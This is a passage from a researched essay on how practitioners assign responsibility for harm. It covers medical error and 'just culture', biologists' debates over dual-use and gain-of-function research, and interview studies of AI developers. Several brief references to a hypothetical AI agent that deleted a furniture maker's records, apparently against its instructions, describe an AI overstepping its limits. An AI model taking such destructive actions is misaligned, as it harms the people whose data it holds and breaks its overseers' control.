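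### The turn to systems

The surgeon Lucian Leape made the most influential case for change in *Error in Medicine* (1994). He argued that doctors learn during training to see an error as a failure of character, and that a common reaction was "How can there be an error without negligence?" Hospitals relied on training and punishment because they assumed that anyone careful enough would make no mistakes.

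Leape responded with figures from one intensive care unit, where staff performed an average of 178 actions per patient per day and made 1.7 errors. They were right about 99 percent of the time, which is an impressive record for a person. Scolding is unlikely to eliminate the remaining errors, because much of what people do is automatic, and a tired or distracted person can do the wrong thing without deciding to be careless.

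Leape gave the example of a nurse who gives a drug to the wrong patient. The usual response was to tell the nurse to check more carefully. He wanted hospitals to ask why the nurse had so many patients, and why safety depended on one person's attention at the last moment. He thought bar codes like those at a supermarket checkout would probably do more good than telling nurses to be careful.

Five years later the Institute of Medicine, which advised the American government on health, made this argument official in *To Err Is Human* (1999). The report attributed most errors to faulty systems and conditions that led people to make mistakes or fail to prevent them, not to a "bad apple" problem. It cited estimates that errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans in hospital each year, and set a goal of at least halving errors in five years.

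American hospitals did not come close to showing that they had met that goal. In *Five Years After To Err Is Human*, Leape and the paediatrician Donald Berwick wrote that there were still few proven, measured results. They also noted a fear that taking blame off individuals would weaken doctors' accountability.

Later evidence is mixed. In 2010 Christopher Landrigan and colleagues found no significant change in the overall rate of harm at ten North Carolina hospitals between 2002 and 2007. In 2022 Noel Eldridge and colleagues reported that, in a national sample of about 245,000 patients, harmful events fell by roughly a third between 2010 and 2019 among people who had major surgery or were treated for heart attacks, heart failure or pneumonia. But when David Bates and colleagues examined 2018 records from 11 Massachusetts hospitals, they found that nearly one admission in four involved some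 harm from care, and about 7 percent involved harm that reviewers judged preventable.

None of these studies isolates the effect of the systems frame, because hospitals also introduced checklists, electronic prescribing and infection controls, and the government began to penalise some failures financially. The systems frame may have helped by persuading hospitals to adopt such measures, but that would be different from making any doctor feel more responsible.

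Reporting remained poor. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospital staff had reported only 14 percent of the harmful events that Medicare patients suffered. Administrators said that staff had probably not seen most of the unreported events as something to report, so fear of blame was not their main explanation. This resembles the problem at NASA, where people became so used to damage that it no longer alarmed them.

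It is also unclear how much the framing changed on the wards. In an interview with Managed Care, a trade magazine, Leape called the punitive mindset the biggest obstacle still found in most health care institutions. *On the Prospects for a Blame Free Medical Culture* (2009), based on interviews with 163 American physicians, found that self-blame was ingrained, brought doctors some benefits and limited their interest in systems. Official language had shifted to systems ten years earlier, so at least in medicine, a structural explanation does not automatically remove people's sense of responsibility.

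### Whom doctors and patients blamed

In 2002, three years after *To Err Is Human*, Robert Blendon's team from Harvard and the Kaiser Family Foundation asked 831 American doctors and 1,207 members of the public about preventable errors that cause serious harm. In each group, 55 percent said that mistakes by individual professionals were a more important cause than mistakes by institutions. *Medical Errors* (Kaiser Family Foundation, 2002) gives the full results.

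The doctors gave a different impression when they rated particular causes. Fifty-three percent rated a shortage of nurses as very important and 50 percent gave that rating to overwork, stress or fatigue, but only 15 percent gave it to uncaring professionals. Perhaps they thought individuals make mistakes because of their working conditions. If so, a practitioner's answer to a single question about who is to blame leaves out most of what they believe.

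The team also described a surgeon who fails to notice a patient's recorded antibiotic allergy and orders the drug, which a nurse then gives. Half the respondents read that the patient got a rash and recovered, and half that he died. Ninety-three percent of doctors said the surgeon bore a lot of responsibility, compared with 91 percent of the public, although defensive attribution theory might predict that doctors would excuse someone who resembles them. Eighty-one percent of doctors also assigned a lot of responsibility to the nurse, compared with 50 percent of the public.

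Doctors were more lenient than the public about punishment. Among those who held the surgeon responsible, 5 percent of doctors wanted the surgeon's licence suspended, against 37 percent of the public. The surgeon did the same thing in both versions of the case, but 4 percent of these doctors thought the surgeon should be sued when the patient recovered, and 55 percent did when the patient died. The share who assigned a lot of responsibility rose only from 90 to 95 percent.

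These results suggest that practitioners can agree that a colleague is responsible and still resist punishment. A survey that measured only whether AI engineers wanted a careless colleague punished could badly underestimate how responsible they thought that colleague was. It would also provide little evidence of how they judged themselves.

### The problem of hand washing

By 2009 Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, two leaders of the safety movement, thought it had gone too far. In *Balancing "no blame" with accountability in patient safety* (2009), they chose hand hygiene as their main example of a rule that hospitals should enforce. Everyone knew that clean hands prevent infections, but doctors still skipped the step. They proposed penalties for repeated failures, mostly temporary suspension from practising at the hospital.

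In the blog post *Physician Accountability for Violation of Safety Rules*, Wachter (2009) wrote that most hospitals had hand-cleaning rates between 30 and 70 percent. When he asked what they were doing about it, he was always told "we're trying to fix the system." He found this hard to believe when corridors had a gel dispenser every two feet. He added that his own hospital would suspend him for failing to sign his patients' discharge notes, but would do nothing if he didn't clean his hands for five years.

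Wachter still accepted that most errors were innocent slips for which blame was useless, but he called "no blame" a tool that suited only some problems. Aviation had stopped punishing honest errors while still enforcing its safety procedures. Chesley Sullenberger, the pilot who landed an airliner on the Hudson River, told Wachter that if a pilot refused to complete a checklist, the co-pilot would not take off and the airline would fire the pilot.

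Hand washing is the clearest case in medicine of practitioners blaming the system for their own shortcuts. But Wachter did not show that the systems frame had caused the problem. Researchers were reporting low rates of hand washing in the early 1980s, well before Leape's article, so doctors were also skipping it when errors were blamed on individuals. The systems frame may only have given them a more respectable excuse. Psychologists later tested whether the wording of a sign beside a dispenser could change how often staff washed their hands.

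In a comment under the post, the physician Davis Liu mentions a hospital where the chief executive personally confronted staff who had not washed their hands. Compliance supposedly rose from 7 percent to between 85 and 90 percent. Even if this anecdote is true, the staff may have been responding to the chief executive's presence without feeling more responsible for their patients. Another reader pointed out that pilots have a reason to follow procedures that doctors lack, because pilots are on the plane themselves.

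Some surgeons went further than Wachter. *Current challenges and future perspectives for patient safety in surgery* argues that the systems approach has reached its limits and calls for a "culture of individual accountability" led by physicians. It argues that even a perfect system, with training, signs and dispensers everywhere, will not achieve full compliance unless individuals answer for what they do.

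### A rule for deciding who is at fault

"Just culture" is an attempt to keep both explanations. The best-known version comes from David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who wrote a guide for hospital executives in 2001. He separates three kinds of behaviour. Human error is an unintended slip, and the response is to console the person. At-risk behaviour is a habit whose danger the person either no longer notices or believes is justified, and the response is coaching. Reckless behaviour means much the same as in criminal law, and the response is punishment.

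Hospitals have turned this idea into decision trees. With a typical one, reviewers consider whether the person intended harm, then whether illness or drugs impaired them, then whether they knowingly departed from a safe and workable procedure. Finally, they use what safety specialists call the substitution test and consider whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same in that situation. If so, the fault probably lies mainly in working conditions.

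The case of the surgeon who missed the allergy illustrates the rule. How the rule applies depends on why the surgeon missed it, which the survey did not record. The details in the table are hypothetical.

| Why the surgeon ordered the drug | Category | What happens to the surgeon | What the hospital should examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| He checked the record, but the allergy was on a second page that looked blank. | Human error | Somebody consoles him. | The layout of the record |
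| He stopped reading allergy notes years ago, because the pharmacy always catches problems. | At-risk behaviour | A senior colleague coaches him. | Why skipping the notes became normal, and whether the pharmacy's check works |
| The nurse warned him about the allergy, and he told her to give the drug anyway because he was in a hurry. | Reckless behaviour | The hospital disciplines him. | Why the nurse felt unable to refuse |

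Under this rule it should not matter whether the patient recovered or died. The rule deliberately departs from how people usually judge, since the survey showed that they let the outcome affect their judgment.

The middle category, at-risk behaviour, is the most useful for the argument about AI. In the hypothetical case of the deleted furniture records, it probably describes both the engineer who gave the agent access to every folder and the colleague who twice postponed the backup test. Bensinger's machine-learning researcher, who does not feel reckless, could accept that description without contradicting their view of themselves. The description also implies that the company should ask why setting up narrower access took a whole day. An experiment would be needed to show whether engineers would find it easier to accept.

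One weakness of the rule is that it can excuse carelessness shared by a whole group. If every surgeon on a ward has stopped reading allergy notes, each of them passes the substitution test, because a colleague would have done the same. NASA's engineers would also have passed it easily in the Challenger case. A court that followed the tugboat case would be stricter, because it would ask whether the whole profession had been taking too little care.

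Sidney Dekker, the safety researcher who warned with Nyce about power in accident investigations, objects to the categories. He argues that no act is inherently culpable, and that simple rules cannot separate acceptable from unacceptable conduct. Somebody has to decide that a habit was "reckless", usually after a bad outcome, and that person usually ranks above the accused. Marx's rule gives them a procedure, but they still have to make the difficult judgement.

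### Individuals inside systems

In *What is the role of individual accountability in patient safety?*, Aveling, Parker and Dixon-Woods (2015) tested both approaches against ordinary hospital work. They studied three hospitals in England and two in low-income African countries, interviewing 126 people and observing staff for more than 660 hours. In their view, people are accountable only if they know the standard, have the job of meeting it and have enough freedom and resources to do so.

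Those conditions were often not met. African wards lacked written protocols, or their staff had never learned them. English wards had so many protocols, and changed them so often, that staff could not keep up. Staff everywhere were short of equipment and colleagues. An English anaesthetist trying to put a breathing tube into a child had only one laryngoscope, the instrument for seeing into the throat, and it was the wrong size.

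But the researchers also saw people use these real shortages as excuses. In one African hospital, a very sick baby waited hours for fluids and antibiotics. The junior doctor initially blamed the parents for not bringing any medicine, and later said that supplies had run out. Within minutes, a senior doctor found what the baby needed nearby. The junior had hardly looked, because staff assumed that nothing was ever available. In an English hospital, staff finished cleaning a bed while a frail patient hung in distress from another bed, having half fallen out of it.

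At a meeting about newborn twins who had died of an infection, the staff learned that the doctor on duty had not made his Sunday round. The senior doctor refused to blame the hospital, saying, "The system may have problems, but you must do your part." Bosk's surgeons would have recognised the missed round as a normative error.

Aveling and colleagues concluded that treating individuals and systems as alternatives is a mistake. Staff work within the habits of a ward, but they also strengthen or weaken those habits by following or breaking them. Managers are individuals too, and talk about "the system" can hide their decisions. This view is better than choosing between the negligence and structural frames, because an engineer who blames a company's culture is usually part of it.

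Harsh accountability did not work well either. Some trainees in the African hospitals feared humiliation or unfair prosecution and falsified their records of what had happened. Staff in England feared bullying and damage to their careers if they raised concerns. Aveling and colleagues thought sanctions were necessary for clear failures of duty but useful only when staff trusted the process. Their study was observational and covered five hospitals, so it cannot be used to estimate how much any change in blame would alter the number of patients harmed.

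### How far the comparison reaches

Doctors usually meet the people they harm. The house officers in Wu's study knew their patients, and many had watched them die, so they hardly needed a particular framing of error to see that the harm concerned them. Framing may matter more in AI, where an engineer who never meets the victims has fewer other ways to recognize their own part in the harm.

Doctors also hold licences. A hospital can suspend a surgeon and a state board can end a career, but engineers need no licence to train a model for an AI company. Lawsuits and licensing boards were two of the common reasons for silence in Sexton's survey. Individual engineers currently face little of either, so they might be more willing than doctors to admit a shortcut, although they can still lose their jobs. Licensing of the kind Sharma proposes could make engineers feel more responsible, but it could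 also give them more reason to hide mistakes.

A third difference is that medicine has a recognised standard of care. Aveling's study of hospitals shows that staff often don't know the standard, but for hand washing at least, there is no serious dispute about what it is. Wachter wanted penalties only for failing to follow mature practices of this kind. Parts of AI work have such practices too. Software engineers have known for decades that they should test backups and give a program no more access than it needs, and the negligence frame fits an engineer who skips either. It fits the release of a powerful new model less well because, as Weil argued, following best practice may not be enough.

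## How did biologists respond when the danger was described as bioterrorism, and then as laboratory accidents?

Biologists who work with dangerous germs also disagree about whether following best practice is enough. Over about a decade, they heard the danger in their research described in two ways. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the anthrax letters that followed, security specialists framed the danger as misuse, warning that terrorists could use published science to make weapons. From 2011, and more strongly from 2014, critics warned that a germ might escape from the laboratory that had made it more dangerous. This warning is closer to the negligence frame, although the critics' main statement did not accuse any scientist of carelessness.

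### "Someone else would have done it"

"Dual-use" research can be used for good or harm. Malcolm Dando, who worked in peace studies, and Brian Rappert, a sociologist, reported how working scientists talked about the dual-use problem in *Codes of Conduct for the Life Sciences* (2005). They wanted to inform diplomats who were about to discuss codes of conduct under the treaty that bans biological weapons.

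Between October 2004 and May 2005, Dando and Rappert ran 25 seminars in university life-science departments, all but one of them in the United Kingdom. Staff and postgraduates came because the seminars were part of their department's regular series, so the audience was not limited to people who already worried about weapons. Dando and Rappert showed slides about published experiments that had alarmed security specialists. They asked the audience whether scientists should have done the work, whether journals should have published it, and whether a committee should review such projects in advance. The best-known example was an Australian study of a mouse virus, but it was very unusual for more than a tenth of an audience to have heard of it.

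Dando and Rappert analysed 17 of the seminars in detail and found little evidence that participants saw bioterrorism as a substantial threat or thought that life-science research contributed to it. A few worried that a paper could give terrorists a roadmap. Most of those who spoke thought the danger lay in cheap, simple weapons or in countries with weak regulation. One said there was less reason to worry about "responsible institutions such as universities". Another argued that a review committee would burden honest researchers and miss anyone working in a garden shed.

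This is what critics of the misuse frame would expect. But the participants also had excuses that did not depend on a malicious actor. One of the most common was that science is inevitable, so if one laboratory refused to do an experiment, another would do it. A participant compared stopping such work to stopping the sun from rising. Many seemed to think of themselves as small cogs in a large system. They also talked about the pressure to publish, and in one seminar the interviewer's suggestion that the rule was now "publicise or perish" drew a chorus of agreement. These excuses come more from the structural frame than from the misuse frame.

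The participants believed that scientists have responsibilities. One called value-free science a myth, and others said that scientists who take public money have a duty to report what they find. But the participants felt much less responsible for what a stranger might do with knowledge than for sharing it. This resembles Bandura's distinction between a sense of duty and a sense of accountability.

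The seminars are limited evidence about framing. Dando and Rappert inferred participants' views from open discussion and never asked them directly whether their work added to the threat. They thought direct questions might make people defensive, and when they did challenge the idea that science is inevitable, the conversation tended to stop. They had no comparison group that heard about laboratory accidents instead. Most participants had hardly thought about the subject before, so they may have lacked concern because they lacked information, regardless of how the danger was described.

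Later seminars make ignorance a less convincing explanation. Rappert, Chevrier and Dando report in *In-Depth Implementation of the BTWC* that they took the same format to the Netherlands, Finland, South Africa and the United States in 2005 and 2006. Nearly all of the American organizations they visited received funding for biodefence research, and their scientists knew much more about the issue than British scientists did, but they responded in broadly the same way. In South Africa, where opinion differed sharply between institutions, some participants also placed the problem elsewhere by calling bioterrorism an American preoccupation.

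The main exception was a British seminar attended mostly by first-year biology students. They leaned towards limiting publication, giving up some lines of research and regulating the rest. They had heard the same misuse frame as their professors, but had no grants, papers or careers that depended on such work. One group of students is not conclusive evidence, but their response suggests that a listener's professional position may matter as much as how the danger is described.

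### Scientists who changed their own work

Some American biologists said that the threat of misuse had already changed what they did. The National Research Council's *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (2009) reports on a questionnaire that the council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) sent in 2007 to 10,000 life scientists in the association. Twenty percent answered at least part of it, and 16 percent completed it.

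Of the 1,744 people who answered the relevant question, 260 (15 percent) said they had acted out of concern about dual-use research, although no government rule required it. Some had broken off collaborations, dropped projects or kept results to themselves. Much of this happened while they were planning research or choosing collaborators. The report's committee noted that some of its members had expected fewer such changes.

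So practitioners sometimes still feel responsible under the misuse frame. However, a few respondents described foreigners as a security risk, and the committee worried that some scientists were overreacting by excluding foreigners from their laboratories. A scientist who does this takes responsibility for keeping a suspected culprit out, but does not have to reconsider the experiments. The misuse frame might similarly lead an AI engineer to screen customers more strictly but leave the product unchanged.

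Respondents were more willing to accept responsibility than outside control. Eighty-seven percent thought the scientist leading a project should be the first to assess whether others could misuse it, but only 26 percent wanted more federal oversight and 21 percent supported restrictions on publishing findings. Many were also unsure whether the warnings applied to them. Fewer than half of those who said they did dual-use research thought it fell into any of the seven categories that government advisers considered most worrying.

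The committee warned against applying the results to American life scientists in general. Few people had replied, the committee could not compare them with those who had not, and the sample included only members whose email addresses the association had. The committee added that scientists in fields such as biodefence might have been more aware of the issue and so more likely to reply. If none of the people who didn't reply had changed anything, under 3 percent of those contacted would have acted. The survey therefore shows that some practitioners act when the danger is framed as misuse, but not how many do. It also relied on their own accounts of what they had done.

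### One kind of research, two dangers

In 2011 a dispute began over experiments that enabled a bird flu virus to spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin were the scientists most closely associated with this work. In *Gain-of-Function Research*, Selgelid (2016) recounts how the dispute developed.

At first the debate was largely about whether malicious readers could misuse the papers. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the American government, recommended that journals leave out the details of the methods. It later approved full publication of revised versions, which appeared in 2012. Supporters said the findings would help health officials recognise a dangerous natural strain early and prepare vaccines. Critics doubted these benefits and feared that the papers would help somebody make a weapon.

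Critics had also worried from early on that the virus might escape. In January 2012 influenza researchers voluntarily stopped this kind of work, and they resumed only in early 2013, after regulators had tightened the safety rules. This pause is the clearest case in the episode of practitioners restraining themselves. People were already discussing both dangers when it began, so it can't be attributed to either description alone.

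Selgelid points out that people then spoke less of "dual-use research" and more of "gain-of-function research", meaning work likely to make a germ spread more easily or cause worse disease. The newer term shifts attention from what a reader might do with a result to what the researcher makes. Selgelid adds that the risk of an accident may be easier to estimate than the risk of an attack.

In 2014, incidents involving smallpox, anthrax and bird flu at American government laboratories gave the argument about accidents much more force. On July 14 the Cambridge Working Group (2014), whose 18 original signatories included specialists in public health, biology and law, issued a statement. It said that incidents with regulated germs were happening more than twice a week in American laboratories, and that an accident with a newly created flu strain could start an outbreak nobody could stop. The group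 wanted scientists to curtail experiments that create potential pandemic germs until there had been an objective, numerical assessment of the risks, benefits and safer alternatives.

A few weeks later a rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that researchers could study dangerous germs safely and had to do so to understand disease. In *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens*, CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, counted 36 scientists behind the statement and reported that the group included Fouchier and Kawaoka. The group argued that extensive regulation was already in place and that the best protection was to run laboratories well, "as opposed to limiting the types of experiments that are done". It also said that the benefits of research are often unexpected and so hard to weigh against the risks in advance.

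On October 17 the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and the coronavirus diseases SARS and MERS. It asked the NSABB to recommend a policy on funding such work.

### Did researchers own the risk or defend themselves?

Scientists for Science accepted that researchers must keep their laboratories safe, and called this the most important line of defence. But the group also said it was united in defending the reputation of science, "and microbiology in particular". One of its founders, writing in Boston University's *Battling Ebola. It’s Our Problem, Too*, urged scientists to talk to the public instead of avoiding attention, and said that banning certain kinds of experiment was not rational.

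In *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets*, Fouchier (2015) questioned the assumptions behind critics' estimates of how often laboratory workers would become infected and pass the virus on. He also described his own precautions: only experienced and specially trained staff could enter the laboratory, they worked with animals in pairs to reduce mistakes, and all of them had been vaccinated.

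Dando and Rappert's participants could say that the danger lay with terrorists or badly regulated countries. Fouchier could not easily say that about an accident in his own laboratory, so he argued that he was careful enough, much as NASA's engineers could have pointed to years of completed reviews. If this contrast is typical, describing the danger as laboratory accidents helped researchers take the second step of the chain, recognising that the warning was about them. It did not reliably lead to the third step, because they could still reject the warning's conclusion.

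Scientists who defend their laboratory may still feel responsible for its safety. Fouchier may have taken such elaborate precautions because he felt strongly responsible, and he may have been right about the risk. Anthony Fauci, then director of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, had concluded that the scientists at the centre of the dispute had worked safely.

The best evidence about who took which side comes from the two groups' petitions. *Disparate foundations of scientists' policy positions on contentious biomedical research* (Edelmann, Moody and Light, 2017) matched 378 signatories to 19,257 of their publications. Scientists who specialised in virology or immunology, the fields closest to the disputed experiments, were more likely to support Scientists for Science. Those working on public health or the evolution of genes were more likely to support the Cambridge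 Working Group, but their choice depended more on which side their past collaborators had taken.

Edelmann and colleagues suggest that virologists and immunologists trusted the safety procedures more because they knew them better. They think money is an unlikely explanation for most signatories, who had no direct interest in the experiments. But the pattern also fits defensive attribution, the theory that people play down a culprit's fault when they could end up in the same position, and Vaughan's account of NASA, where long familiarity made a danger seem acceptable. The data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. They come from one moment and leave out scientists who signed nothing, and a signature records an opinion about policy, not felt responsibility. There was no similar pair of petitions about bioterrorism, so nobody can tell whether researchers defended themselves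 harder against one description than the other.

The dispute is also an imperfect test of the negligence frame. The Cambridge Working Group stressed that even the most secure laboratories are fallible, which is closer to Perrow's view that some accidents are inevitable than to an accusation of negligence. ABSA, an association of biosafety professionals, came closer to such an accusation when it said that safe practices were already proven and available, and that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the government agency that helps write the rules for other laboratories, must apply them to its own work.

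In a comment under the Scientists for Science statement, a reader who had traded in used laboratory equipment for 12 years wrote that laboratories too often left instruments in empty buildings or moved them without certificates of decontamination. Neither group's statement mentioned such everyday lapses. The comment is one person's recollection, but a biologist might recognise these lapses more easily than see their own place in a debate about pandemics.

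### What else had changed

By 2014, much more had changed than the description of the danger. Accidents had happened at respected laboratories, whereas most of the British seminar participants had been discussing attacks that seemed remote. The seminars also covered all of the life sciences, while the later dispute was about a small set of experiments. Scientists who did those experiments would have found it hard to think the critics meant someone else, however the critics had worded the warning.

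Biologists also had more at stake in 2014. The controls that Dando and Rappert discussed were mostly hypothetical for British academics, but in 2014 the critics wanted particular experiments to stop, and within months the US government had paused funding. People whose work is under threat may defend it strongly even if they feel very responsible for its safety. The Ebola epidemic in West Africa also gave supporters of the research a new argument. Minutes of the NSABB (2014) record that the outbreak highlighted the importance of studying dangerous germs.

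The warnings also increasingly came from fellow scientists, though Dando, who had run the seminars on bioterrorism, joined the Cambridge Working Group too. *An accident waiting to happen*, which he co-wrote, criticised American laboratories but also cited China's poor record on containment and repeated a British scientist's charge that a Chinese team had been "appallingly irresponsible". The accident framing, like the bioterrorism one, can therefore place responsibility on other people, and a reader in a well-run European laboratory could agree with the whole paper without feeling responsible.

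*The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*, a 2023 editorial, says that the controversy "was never resolved" and that COVID-19 revived it. A 2024 U.S. policy combined the oversight of dual-use research with that of potential pandemic germs. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to replace the policy and, in the meantime, to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

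## Whom do people who build AI hold responsible for its harms?

Unlike Fouchier, who ran his experiments in his own laboratory, people who build AI usually pass their work to others before it reaches anyone it could hurt. In interviews since 2019, most have accepted that AI can do harm but disagreed about whose job it is to prevent it. These interviews are the most direct evidence on the second step of the chain, whether practitioners think the description of the culprit fits them, but the researchers asked about ethics in general and did not compare frames.

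### Orders from above, surprises from below

For *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, Orr and Davis (2020) interviewed 21 people in Australia, seven each from universities, the public sector and private companies. The participants' projects included government chatbots, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. Orr and Davis asked them how each project ran from start to finish and where fairness and ethics came in, but let them decide what counted as ethics. They then sorted everything participants said about ethics into themes.

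All 21 practitioners considered ethics a critical part of their work, and they knew about failures such as the fatal Uber crash. But they attributed much of the responsibility to others. In their accounts, lawmakers, employers and clients decide what a system should do, practitioners make it work, and users and the system itself then produce effects that nobody can fully foresee.

Some practitioners relied on the law. One said an organization first asks "is this legal?", and that the question of whether something is ethical is too "nebulous" to compete. Others trusted their employer. One called their company "highly, highly ethical" and said its motto guided the business, but could not remember what the letters of the motto stood for. A third practitioner would refuse to break the law for a client but otherwise thought "it's up to the client".

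Participants also shifted responsibility to users. One compared AI developers to a gun maker who supplies an army: "you just did your job and you made the tool." Another imagined having to explain a patient's death from a medical AI error. The developers would say that they had missed the fault "not because we were negligent, but just because it is so complicated" and that accidents sometimes happen.

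This argument is very close to the use of "accident" that Krueger objected to, and it is a direct reply to the negligence frame. But the practitioner was describing what developers would have to argue, and may not have found it convincing. The practitioner also said that autonomous agents don't really exist, because people and machines produce the results together.

Practitioners held themselves partly responsible, mainly because nobody else understood the technical choices. One worried that developers make trade-offs "naively", based on their own experience, and fail to see what these mean for other people. Another described settling for a small improvement because "I have only got the afternoon". The negligence frame is about ordinary shortcuts like this one, though nothing in the remark suggests that the shortcut endangered anyone.

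### "I didn't make the gun"

Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. Some worked for companies, from start-ups to multinationals, and others for universities or on open-source projects, whose code anyone can use. They were interested in modules, the ready-made parts that a developer can use without knowing how they work. For example, a university might publish a method that other people turn into a free, trained model, which a firm then installs in a power plant's camera system to detect intruders.

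The engineers consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but almost always thought preventing it was the job of someone earlier or later in this chain. Those who made general-purpose tools felt furthest from any harm. One compared himself to a man who sells pipe-making equipment to a customer who then uses it to make gun barrels. He did not know how he could stop that, "because I didn't make the gun".

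An engineer in the middle of the chain assembled a machine translation demo from other people's components. He did not take full responsibility for the software framework because he had not built it. He did not check the translations for bias because he expected viewers to care about speed and accuracy scores. In his view, "the final responsibility lies at the client's side".

A technical lead who built virtual-reality software for defence customers was relieved that program managers dealt with the users, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects" of the work.

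Widder and Nafus thought the translation engineer was stating what he took to be a fact, without trying to excuse himself. If so, this may not have been moral disengagement in Bandura's sense. He also left himself out of his sentences, saying that the data "was taken from official available sources", as though nobody had chosen it.

People in such a chain would probably see the hypothetical case of the deleted furniture records in a similar way. One company trained the language model, volunteers wrote the code that connects it to storage, and the software company assembled the product. The people who trained the model could truthfully say that they had never heard of the furniture maker, and the volunteers could truthfully say that they had no say over which folders the agent could open. This is how the problem of many hands arises. The engineer who granted the access has a weaker case, but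 could still say that the model should have obeyed its instructions.

Participants found it harder to deny responsibility for a harm when they stopped thinking like engineers. One dreaded telling people he worked in AI, because they asked whether he was helping drones kill people. He did not know how involved he was, but admitted that militaries had used AI for that.

Another engineer had to review training videos for a client who wanted to monitor garment workers. The client called the project "object tracking", an example of the euphemisms Bandura described. But in the videos she saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and she realised the system would report them for taking a break. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client went away. Widder and Nafus suggest she may have been the only person who watched the videos.

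Her reaction fits the finding from Milgram's experiments that people are less willing to cause harm when the victim is close. It also suggests that the division of labour matters partly because it determines who sees the victim. *Machine learning for precision medicine* reports some success with a design exercise meant to create this closeness, in which health-care developers imagined themselves as the people affected by their choices. The exercise was hypothetical, so it does not show what they would do at work.

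### Two kinds of developer in one industry

Developers of health-care AI can expect their products to affect patients, yet they disagree widely about their own responsibility. *Not in my AI* (Nichol, Halley and colleagues, 2022) analysed interviews from 2019 and 2020 with 40 people at 15 American organizations, mostly health-care software companies. Their products predict, for example, which patients are likely to get worse or return to hospital. The interviewers asked about benefits, harms and regulation but not directly about responsibility, so the researchers looked for remarks that revealed participants' views on it.

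At one end of the range, a developer said that if the software wrongly flagged someone who then went through a distressing treatment, the blame "at least partly does lay on our shoulders". Another described building a system that decides insurance claims. Its makers can set it to reject fewer valid claims, but it will then pay more invalid ones. The developer said that managers rarely understand this trade-off, which gives the data scientist "tremendous powers", and would choose to have more people's claims paid.

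One developer thought bias might be a problem in medical devices but did not "see a huge amount of risk" in decision-support software, the developer's own field. The researchers called this kind of remark "not in my AI". Another said that the doctor makes the decision and the software only points the doctor in a direction. Others relied on federal law, blamed users' motives, or said the question was outside their expertise.

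The researchers identified eight such ways of playing down the risk or the developer's part in it. They compared these to Bandura's moral disengagement, but did not claim to know what the developers were thinking. Almost no developers both made these remarks and showed moral concern. In a later analysis of the same interviews, 70 percent of participants showed some moral engagement, but for most of them this meant being aware of a moral issue. Fewer accepted responsibility, and few described doing anything to prevent harm.

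In the companion paper *Developer Perspectives on Potential Harms of Machine Learning Predictive Analytics*, Nichol, Sankar and colleagues (2023) looked for personal or organizational characteristics associated with a better appreciation of harms. They found none, though 40 people may be too few to reveal a pattern. They also noticed that developers who mentioned regulation as a safeguard often knew little about the rules that applied to their products.

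Some participants thought the technology industry was part of the problem. One contrasted its "tolerance to failure" with medicine, where "you're not allowed to fail with people". Another found health-care work frightening because a mistake could kill somebody, whereas a mistake elsewhere might only mean that an Uber did not show up.

The split between the two groups is hard to attribute entirely to the way companies organize work, because these developers made similar products in the same industry and only some felt responsible. They may have heard different descriptions of the risk, or they may have differed as individuals. The interviews are not enough to determine which.

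### Caring about a harm and being able to prevent it

Developers who accept responsibility still need time and permission to act on it. In *Engineers on responsibility*, Drage, McInerney and Browne (2024) studied interviews from 2020 and 2021 with AI practitioners and other staff at one multinational technology company. They found that engineers had little incentive to take responsibility for mundane maintenance, even though AI systems cannot function without it. They also argued that a fixed division of responsibility does not suit AI, since products and business partners keep changing.

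Testing backups is mundane maintenance, and nothing happens when the backups work. The engineer who tested them therefore has less to show for the week than a colleague who launched a feature. The negligence frame might make an engineer feel guilty about postponing the test, but it would not change who gets promoted. Drage and colleagues recommend that companies value maintenance and care more highly.

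In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) provide the best evidence that people can feel responsible and still be unable to act. In 2022 they surveyed 115 software engineers who had worried about the ethics of their work, and interviewed 21 of them. They did not limit the study to AI, but most interviewees had built "smart" machines of some kind. The most common worries were about military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

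Engineers had more success with small problems than with large ones. One interviewee reported an error in a simulation of construction cranes. Several serious crane accidents had made everyone nervous, so the organization investigated and found a mistake in data entry. In another case, a client told the same man to round down the coordinates of people's homes, which would have wrongly denied some of them insurance. He had lost belongings in a flood himself, and he proposed that the software answer "maybe" for homes near a boundary so somebody could check. The client told him she did not care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned.

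He seems to have felt responsible in both cases, but the people in charge wanted the problem fixed only in the first. A concern about a whole product or industry was even harder to resolve. An engineer at a payday lender thought that raising his real objection would amount to asking the founders to close the company.

Money and immigration status also affected what engineers felt able to do. Some had savings or parents who could help, while others had families to support. One interviewee pointed out that Indian engineers on American H-1B visas may have to leave the country if they lose a job and cannot quickly find another. Some engineers did poor work on purpose or pretended to finish a task. One engineer turned down a contract and later regretted it because the company hired someone else. The engineer thought accepting the job and doing it badly might have been more ethical.

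Refusing sometimes worked. An engineer who feared that a rushed update to hospital software would endanger patients told his manager to write him up or fire him, because he would not do it. Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary. Widder and colleagues concluded that training engineers to notice ethical problems is not enough if they lack the power to solve them. Because the researchers recruited people who already had concerns, their study cannot show how common such engineers are.

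The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) reports on interviews with engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. They could easily name risks such as unfair automated decisions, and many described safeguards they wanted but felt unable to introduce. Employers rewarded speed, and raising concerns could damage a career. Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the study, called this "ethical awareness without ethical agency" and said that more intensive training for individual engineers would not solve the problem. *From Dual-Use Awareness to Dual-Use Agency* makes a similar argument about AI researchers whose work ends up in military systems.

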